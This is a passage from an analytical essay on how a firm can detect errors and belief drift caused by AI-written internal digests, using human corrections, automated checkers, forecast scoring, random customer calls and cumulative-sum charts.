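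The test has to run on a separate copy of the records, with its digest sent only to the testers. If the firm planted a false cancellation in its live records, managers might act on it and later digests might repeat it. Building the test items could take several days, but rerunning them takes little work, so they suit a firm that often changes its model or prompt.

### Correction by the people described

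The people a digest describes may notice errors that no check against the record would find. The closest study, *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026), followed a family instead of a firm. For three months, an 81-year-old woman and her son received daily AI summaries of her activity, based on data from a smartwatch and 33 sensors in her apartment. She received each summary about an hour before her son did, and could remove sentences or send him a message.

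In July, a summary reported that she had taken an afternoon nap. She wrote to her son, "Monday I did NOT take a nap as I was at the doctor's." A researcher had reviewed and approved the summary before she saw it. The error came from an earlier correction. She had complained that the summaries left out her dog walks, so the researchers told the system her routine and instructed it to match the sensor data to her usual activities. The system then appears to have mistaken some motion in the apartment for her usual nap. The researchers changed the instructions again so that the summary would show whether the sensors confirmed each activity. An organisation that fixes an omission by telling its agent what normally happens could introduce the same kind of error.

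She also objected to some summaries in which every sentence was accurate. One described her as "mostly sedentary" and mentioned light activity in the kitchen, which made it sound as though she never went out. The kitchen had many sensors, but little of the equipment could register her walks. Her son could not tell this from the summary.

Her corrections didn't always reach her son. She told the researchers that a sentence in one summary about her waking at 4 a.m. was wrong, but she neither removed it nor told him. She enjoyed finding mistakes at first, but over the three months they came to annoy her, and she said she might just have to accept them. She also removed a sentence about a rise in her heart rate, apparently so that he wouldn't worry. Being able to edit the summaries let her withhold true information as well as correct errors, and he couldn't see what she had removed.

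This was one family with a good relationship and little at stake. In a firm, the people a digest describes have more reason to correct unflattering errors than flattering ones. Suppose a digest has five errors that flatter the support team and five that make it look bad. If the team corrects four of the unflattering errors but only one of the flattering ones, five errors remain, and four of them are flattering. The firm could reduce this problem by letting teams add corrections but not delete sentences, and by showing readers both versions.

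Customers can't normally read a firm's internal digest, so their account managers would have to check it for them. If each spent five minutes a week checking the sentences about their own accounts, Ashdown's account manager would immediately recognise the mistake about the 50 users. But an account manager who mistook a customer's warning for haggling would approve a digest that repeated that misreading.

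### Automated checkers

A language model can check every digest at lower cost than a person. The usual method is to give the model the source and the summary and ask it to flag problems. Such checkers can catch some unsupported claims, but in the tests of stored notes described earlier, they let most of them through. They are worse at finding omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a checker on 500 pairs of medical notes, in which one note was accurate and the other had a single known error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would have achieved 50%. Rewording the instructions or asking several times didn't make the checkers good enough to use on single notes.

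The researchers got better results when they had a model first list the facts in the consultation, then check whether each one was in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt that told the model to do both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. The lead author works at Composo, which runs a commercial checker of this kind, but that product did no better than the others.

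Even with the improved checkers, a pass is only weak evidence that a digest has no serious omission. Suppose half of a firm's weekly digests contain one. A digest that passes the two-step checker still has a 44% chance of containing a serious omission, and one that passes the single prompt has a 40% chance. A flagged digest usually does have an omission, though, so the checkers are worth running as long as nobody treats a pass as approval.

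*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models also struggle to spot passages deleted from a text, and do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. A firm can't add placeholders to a digest unless it already knows what is missing.

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method that Karkehabadi and colleagues developed, tests whether a summary omits a particular fact from its source. Someone first chooses a fact in the source, such as "Harlow's logins fell by a third". The software changes it to a plausible alternative, such as "a tenth", in the source but not in the summary. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source. The change should make the summary much less probable if it includes the fact, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

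The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one version that covered a chosen fact and one that omitted or blurred it. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen summary that omits or blurs the fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that covers it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With up to three alternatives for each fact, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the language model. The best other method they tried, which compared the fact with the summary's text, scored 0.64.

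But the model also reacted to changes in wording that kept the meaning. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking. With one alternative per fact, the score was 0.71 to 0.78, and it fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 when the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewording. Rewording therefore accounts for only part of the fall from 0.83. Twelve of the 80 pairs also had construction faults, but leaving them out hardly changed the main results.

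The method also needs the model's probability for each word or part of a word, which not every commercial service provides. A person must still decide which facts matter, and once they have, they can usually look for those facts in a one-page digest themselves. COVERAGE-TRACE would be more useful to a firm with thousands of summaries to check, if later versions can handle rewording.

The human labels used to grade checkers can also be wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in two standard collections of news summaries. They then reviewed cases where at least one model disagreed with the human label. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other. With the revised labels,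 the models' measured accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points.

The true improvement may be smaller. The two reviewers were study authors, and they could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them. They also didn't review cases where both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes that people and models shared remained. When a checker and an employee disagree about a digest, the firm should give the claim and the record to a third person who hasn't seen either one's reasons. The third person should also review a few of the claims on which the checker and employee agreed.

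## Detecting drift in the shared picture

A digest can match the record because it has influenced what people record. Suppose the Monday digest marks a customer called Pendle as healthy. Pendle's account manager is short of time, so she calls other customers instead. Nobody writes any new notes about Pendle, so the following Monday the agent finds no sign of trouble and marks it healthy again. Meanwhile, Pendle is choosing another supplier. Anyone who checked the digest against the record during these weeks would find no discrepancy.

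### From digest to conduct to record

Software that predicts where crime will happen has the same problem. Police go where the software sends them, and the crimes they record there feed into its next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all the incidents recorded so far. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the true rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the initial records and on luck, and the records never reveal that the rates are equal.

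At the example firm, account managers' calls correspond to the patrols. Unprompted customer complaints correspond to residents' reports to the police, and they reduce the distortion. Suppose small customers have problems 10% of the time and large ones 20%, so small customers should get a third of the calls. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the share they would get in the long run.

| Weight of unprompted complaints in the record | Small customers' share of calls |
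|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 33% |

Customers who go quiet don't complain unprompted, so the top rows describe them best. A real firm would probably do better than the model, in which old incidents count as much as new ones and nobody acts on a hunch.

A digest can also make its own claims come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a medical model can stay accurate after doctors start using it, even though patients do worse. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, but they also respond best to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, so the model distinguishes long from short survival even better than before.

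The same thing could happen with renewals. Suppose 100 customers are due to renew, and the digest marks 50 as healthy and 50 as at risk. If account managers visit everyone, 45 of the healthy customers and 30 of the at-risk customers renew. Then the managers decide that the at-risk customers can't be kept and stop visiting them, so only 20 of them renew. The firm loses ten more customers, but the digest appears more accurate because its AUROC, the chance that it rates a customer who renews above one who leaves (counting ties as half), rises from 0.70 to 0.77.

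The digest was right that these customers were more likely to leave, but the managers wrongly thought them a lost cause. Visits had been keeping ten of them. A firm that judged its digest only by accuracy would miss that mistake.

### Writing for the summariser

Staff may also change what they write when they know an AI will read it. Sociologists call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, studied it in American law schools, which a magazine ranks every year. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, and some found ways to improve their figures without improving the school. Earlier rankings also influenced later ones, because the ranking included a survey of schools' reputations, and respondents who knew little about a school could judge it by its previous rank.

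Companies appear to adjust their language for machines. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that firms whose filings are often read by software avoid words that algorithms count as negative. They avoid words less when only dictionaries for human readers count them as negative. If the example firm's account managers noticed that "problem" lowered a customer's health score, they might start writing "question" instead. Scores would then rise as the habit spread, although the customers were no happier.

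Two sets of experiments suggest that people change their behaviour for an AI reader. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption in the top 30%. People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a human judge (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds against 94). Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than captions of the same length written for a human judge. They also appeared nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, based mainly on how often they pasted in text.

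Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs and college places. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical. In one study, they rated their approach to a task as less intuitive (4.20 on a seven-point scale) than people who expected a human assessor did (4.82). An account manager writing for an AI agent might leave out a hunch that a customer was being evasive, though the hunch could be the most useful part of the note. Neither set of experiments tested notes about other people, and in both the AI's verdict affected the writer's own prospects.

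*AI Summarization Optimization*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, predicts that people in meetings will start tailoring what they say to the AI notetaker. They might repeat their points, or label them with phrases such as "key takeaway", so that the summary includes them. The essay's examples are invented, and it doesn't measure how often this happens.

A 2026 survey about AI and internal communications is sometimes relevant, but it doesn't measure this either. Trade outlets covered it in May, including IT Brief in Lagonsin's *AI summaries overtake workplace communications, Fresh says* (2026). Inside Telecom's *AI Is Rewriting Your CEO's Messages and Most Companies Don't Know It* (2026) reproduces the earliest version, a press release from Fresh dated 18 May. Fresh sells intranet software and is part of Advania UK, so it has a commercial interest in the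 subject. Its survey covered 1,000 professionals in the UK and the US, and the published figures are about how staff read company announcements, not how they write.

Some of those figures changed as people repeated them. The release says 88% of employees use AI to summarise internal communications. In *AI* (2026), David Bowman, Fresh's product director, says 88% have done so and more than half now do it routinely. The release also says 12% of employees read communications in full. In Enterprise Times, this became "only about 12% of internal emails are now read". The outlet noted that it didn't have the full report.

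In Inside Telecom's *Is AI Rewriting Internal Communications Before Employees Ever Read Them?*, Bowman recommends a mild form of writing for the summariser, advising companies to write so clearly that AI can't misrepresent them. He also says the organisations most confident that staff understood their messages had the least evidence for it, though he gives no figures.

### What counts as drift

To measure drift, a firm needs a quantity that managers can estimate and someone can check. The error is the managers' average estimate minus the true value. Drift is a trend in that error away from zero over several periods. The table uses the number of customers a firm loses in each of four quarters to show how drift differs from other patterns.

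| Pattern | True losses | Managers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single mistake | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 7, 12, 12 |
| Steady bias | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Disagreement | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, but individuals range from 4 to 20 |
| Real change that managers notice | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Drift because beliefs move | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 10, 8, 6 |
| Drift because the facts move | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |

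In the last row nobody has changed their mind, so a firm that checked only for changes in managers' beliefs would find nothing. A steady bias can do as much harm as drift, but it suggests a different cause, such as a wrong definition in place from the start.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "shared-understanding drift" more narrowly, for AI agents that keep adapting to one another until their common vocabulary and conventions no longer fit the facts. This drift has no initial error or moment of decision. Drift among managers can start the same way, for example if "healthy" gradually comes to mean "hasn't complained". It can also start with an identifiable mistake, such as the claim that Ashdown is adding 50 users.

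### Asking managers what they believe

The most direct test is to ask managers for estimates and check them later. At the end of each quarter, before finance circulates its count, the example firm could ask its 12 managers how many customers left. They should answer separately so nobody copies the chief executive. The question should be about the quarter that just ended, because a wrong answer about the next one could be an unlucky forecast rather than a wrong belief.

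| Quarter | Customers lost | Average estimate | Spread (standard deviation) | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 1 | −9 |

The managers agreed more closely as their estimates became less accurate. A typical manager's error combines the error of the average estimate with the spread around it, so it grew from √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 customers, to √(9² + 1²), or about 9.1. Someone at a fourth-quarter meeting would hear 12 people give nearly the same figure and would probably conclude that they knew the correct one.

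The survey can also ask each manager what the others would say. This would reveal whether they all privately doubt a figure but think their colleagues believe it, as in the example of the 95% renewal rate. Asking where each belief came from would show how many managers rely on the digest, although people easily forget their sources.

A single number doesn't show how sure a manager is. A manager who gives nine lost customers a 95% chance is surer than one who says nine but thinks 18 quite possible. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Surveying Business Uncertainty*, ask executives for five possible values of their own firm's future sales, employment or investment, with a probability for each. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Change*, collect sales forecasts and a measure of uncertainty from German manufacturers, so surveys of this general kind are feasible.

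Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, checked such answers against hard data. Working through a payments company, they asked 6,594 American firms over five years to forecast their next quarter's revenue, then compared the forecasts with the company's transaction records. Only 18% of forecasts came within 10% of the result, although getting that close usually earned a firm at least $25. Forecasts were 16% too high on average. Firms were also overconfident, expecting only about half the true variance.

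These firms could look up their past revenue on the payments company's dashboard at any time, so access to an accurate record had not been enough. But they had six employees on average, and the owner or chief executive usually answered alone, so the survey measured one person's belief rather than a shared picture. Forecasting next quarter's sales is also harder than knowing how many customers left last quarter.

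Managers of American factories did somewhat better in a survey that Bloom and Davis helped conduct. Their forecasts were less accurate when they expressed more uncertainty, so they had some idea of what they didn't know. But their ranges were still much too narrow.

Surveying managers may change what they know. If they expect a question about lost customers every quarter, they will look up the answer, and that belief will become more accurate while others continue to drift. The firm should vary the questions and not announce them in advance.

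### Scoring forecasts made from the digest

Managers use a digest partly to make predictions, so the firm can also test the digest by scoring those predictions. Suppose 20 customers on annual contracts are due to renew, and the digest gives no cause for concern about any of them. After reading it, the managers put each customer's chance of leaving at 5%. The firm can score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the customer leaves and 0 if it stays. A lower score is better.

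A score means little without something to compare it with. The example firm loses about 15% of its customers a year, so a simple baseline forecast gives every customer a 15% chance of leaving.

| Forecast | Score if 1 of 20 leaves | Score if 4 of 20 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% each, from the digest | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| 15% each, from last year's losses | 0.0575 | 0.1625 |

The digest has helped if one customer leaves, but the managers would have done better to ignore it if four leave. If the 5% forecasts are right and the customers are independent, four or more would leave in only about 1.6% of quarters, so this result would be a strong hint that something is wrong. A change from the first column to the second over several quarters would suggest drift.

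Forecasts also go wrong when managers act on them. If an account manager reads in the digest that Harlow may leave and persuades it to stay, the warning will look like a false alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* includes a proof that a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it can't have been useful for their decisions, because it changed nothing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The firm could do this by noting which customers received extra attention because of the digest and scoring the forecasts about them separately.

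Some large companies have let employees bet on business outcomes. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) examined such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. According to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), they found that the markets had some biases but still forecast better than the alternatives.

An earlier study of Google's markets is closer to the problem of drift, because it used them to track how beliefs spread. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that employees who sat within a few feet of one another traded in similar ways. The markets were too optimistic overall, and more so on days when Google's shares were rising. A large firm could run a similar market and check whether people who read the same digest trade alike. Twelve managers are too few for a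 market, but they can write down their probability estimates instead.

### Comparing readers with people who see customers

Managers' estimates can go wrong for reasons other than the digest. To help find the cause, the firm can ask the same questions of staff who deal with customers directly and seldom read the digest. If the managers' error grows from quarter to quarter and the other group's doesn't, the digest is a likely cause. If both errors grow, the firm may have changed in a way that neither group has noticed.

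Account managers are an imperfect comparison, because each knows a few customers well and may want them to look healthy. Support staff mostly meet customers with problems. For a fairer test, the firm could choose at random which managers receive the digest for a quarter, much as weekly reports were assigned in the retail chain trial. But with six managers in each group and a spread of 4 in their estimates, the two averages would have to differ by about five customers before the firm could rule out chance. A company with hundreds of managers could detect a much smaller difference.

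Some indirect evidence suggests that closeness to the business helps. Bloom and Davis report that forecasts were more accurate where firms left more decisions to individual plants, though those firms may have been better managed in other ways too.

### Evidence from outside the loop

All these tests need a true value from a source the digest can't influence. If the firm took the number of unhappy customers from account managers' notes, Pendle would count as happy, and the managers' belief would appear correct.

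Cash received is a good check on the summaries, because the bank's figure doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about the customer. But it can be slow to change. If a customer who pays annually decides to leave in May, the bank balance may not show it until the following January. Interviews with former customers come later still, but they can reveal when the trouble began and whether anyone at the firm knew. Someone other than the account manager should conduct them, since few customers will tell the person who looked after them that they felt neglected.

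The firm can get earlier evidence by calling some customers at random, whatever the digest reports about them. In Ensign and colleagues' model, an officer who chose areas at random would learn the true crime rates, because the choice wouldn't depend on earlier records. Suppose the firm calls 20 randomly chosen customers each quarter from those marked healthy. If 10% of those customers are thinking of leaving and would admit it, each quarter's calls have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Random calls would also have given Pendle a chance to appear in the record.

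Twenty calls give only a rough measure of the problem. If three of the 20 customers were unhappy, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. But repeating the calls each quarter would show whether "healthy" was becoming less reliable.

### Adding up small errors

Drift is hard to notice partly because each period's error may look ordinary. Engineers face the same difficulty when a factory machine slowly goes out of adjustment. They detect it with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up errors in one direction so that several small ones together can set off an alarm.

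Suppose every Friday the example firm's managers estimate how much cash customers paid that week, and someone subtracts the bank's figure from the average estimate to get the error. In normal times, these errors average zero with a standard deviation of $20,000. Dividing each error by $20,000 gives a standardised error, so an overestimate of $8,000 becomes 0.4.

The chart needs two settings. The allowance, here 0.5, is the amount of error the firm ignores each week. The alarm level, here 3, is the running sum at which the firm investigates. Each week, the firm adds the standardised error to the running sum and subtracts the allowance. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero.

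| Week | Standardised error | Error minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The sum passes 3 in week six, and the chart signals. No single week looks alarming, since an error at least as large as the biggest one, 1.5 ($30,000), would occur by chance about one week in 15. But six overestimates in a row, most of them sizeable, are unusual.

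A steady bias can trigger the alarm as well as a growing error. Six weeks of errors at a constant 1.1 would also have taken the sum past 3. After an alarm, someone should look at the individual errors, which in this case mostly rise. The firm needs a second chart for underestimates, because this one ignores them.

### False alarms and cost

A lower alarm level catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms, as SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* explains. SAS, another maker of statistical software, describes how to choose the settings based on how long the chart should run, on average, before it signals. The table uses a standard approximation, with an allowance of 0.5 and a chart for overestimates only.

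| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a lasting error of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 338 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| 5 | 938 weeks | 10.3 weeks |

One false alarm in more than two years seems tolerable for a single chart, but if the firm tracked ten quantities in both directions at an alarm level of 3, it would have 20 charts and a false alarm roughly every six weeks. Managers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. An alarm level of 4 delays detection by about two more weeks but makes false alarms nearly three times as rare, so it is probably the better choice for a firm with many charts.

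These averages assume that errors are independent from week to week. But a manager who overestimates cash this week will probably do so again next week, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table suggests. The firm should test its settings on past data if it has any. It must also estimate the normal standard deviation from a period when beliefs were sound. If drift had already begun, it would become part of the chart's baseline.

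Few of these tests have been used on managers' beliefs, and there seems to be no published case of a firm using any of them to look for drift caused by AI digests. The times below are rough guesses for the example firm.

| Test | Use in organisations so far | Staff time per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Asking managers for checkable estimates | Large surveys, mainly about future sales | 2 hours |
| Betting on business outcomes | Google, Ford and others | Unsuitable for 12 managers |
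| Scoring forecasts made from the digest | Proposal | 3 hours |
| Comparing readers with customer-facing staff | Proposal | 2 hours |
| Calling random customers to test the digest | Proposal | 5 hours |
| Cumulative-sum chart of managers' errors | Common for factory processes, a proposal for beliefs | 3 hours |

The example firm could start with the quarterly estimates and the random calls, which together take about seven hours. If those showed a growing error, it could then do the slower work of sampling events from the record or regenerating old digests to find the source.

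### Correcting what managers believe

Once the firm finds the cause, it has to correct the text that future runs will read, including stored digests and the agent's notes. This stops the agent from repeating the error, but managers may go on believing what they read in the spring. Psychologists have found that people often continue to rely on a false claim after they have accepted a correction, which is called the continued influence effect. A correction tends to work better if it explains what happened. For example, the firm could tell managers that eighteen customers left last quarter and that the digests missed most of those who had gone quiet, which gives them an explanation to replace the old belief.

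Everyone should receive the correction together, preferably in a meeting, so that each manager knows the others have heard it. Otherwise, some may keep planning around the old figure because they think the others still rely on it.

The firm should also reopen decisions that relied on the error, because correcting the digest won't change them. If a budget assumed nine lost customers a quarter and the true number is 18, the firm will lose 36 more customers over the year than it planned for. At $5,000 a month each, that is $180,000 of monthly revenue, or 9% of the total, by the end of the year. The firm's hiring plan depends on that revenue.

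Correcting the record sometimes requires collecting new information. If account managers stopped calling customers because the digest marked them healthy, a corrected agent will have no notes to find until somebody calls those customers.

The nearest evidence on whether corrections last comes from experiments within Bloom and colleagues' survey. They showed some firms, chosen at random, a dashboard of their recent revenue before asking for a forecast. This reduced bias and overconfidence and raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the result by about two percentage points, but the improvement had gone by later rounds of the survey. Offering up to $400 for an accurate forecast removed about three-quarters of the average optimism, but each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points, and these effects didn't last either. Training and thinking through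 different scenarios had no measurable effect.

Those firms were forecasting sales, and no one had told them that a particular belief was false, so an explicit correction might last longer. The example firm can find out by asking its managers again, without warning, about lost customers two or three quarters later. If their estimates have slipped back towards nine, the firm will need to repeat the correction, perhaps by printing the finance team's count at the top of every digest.
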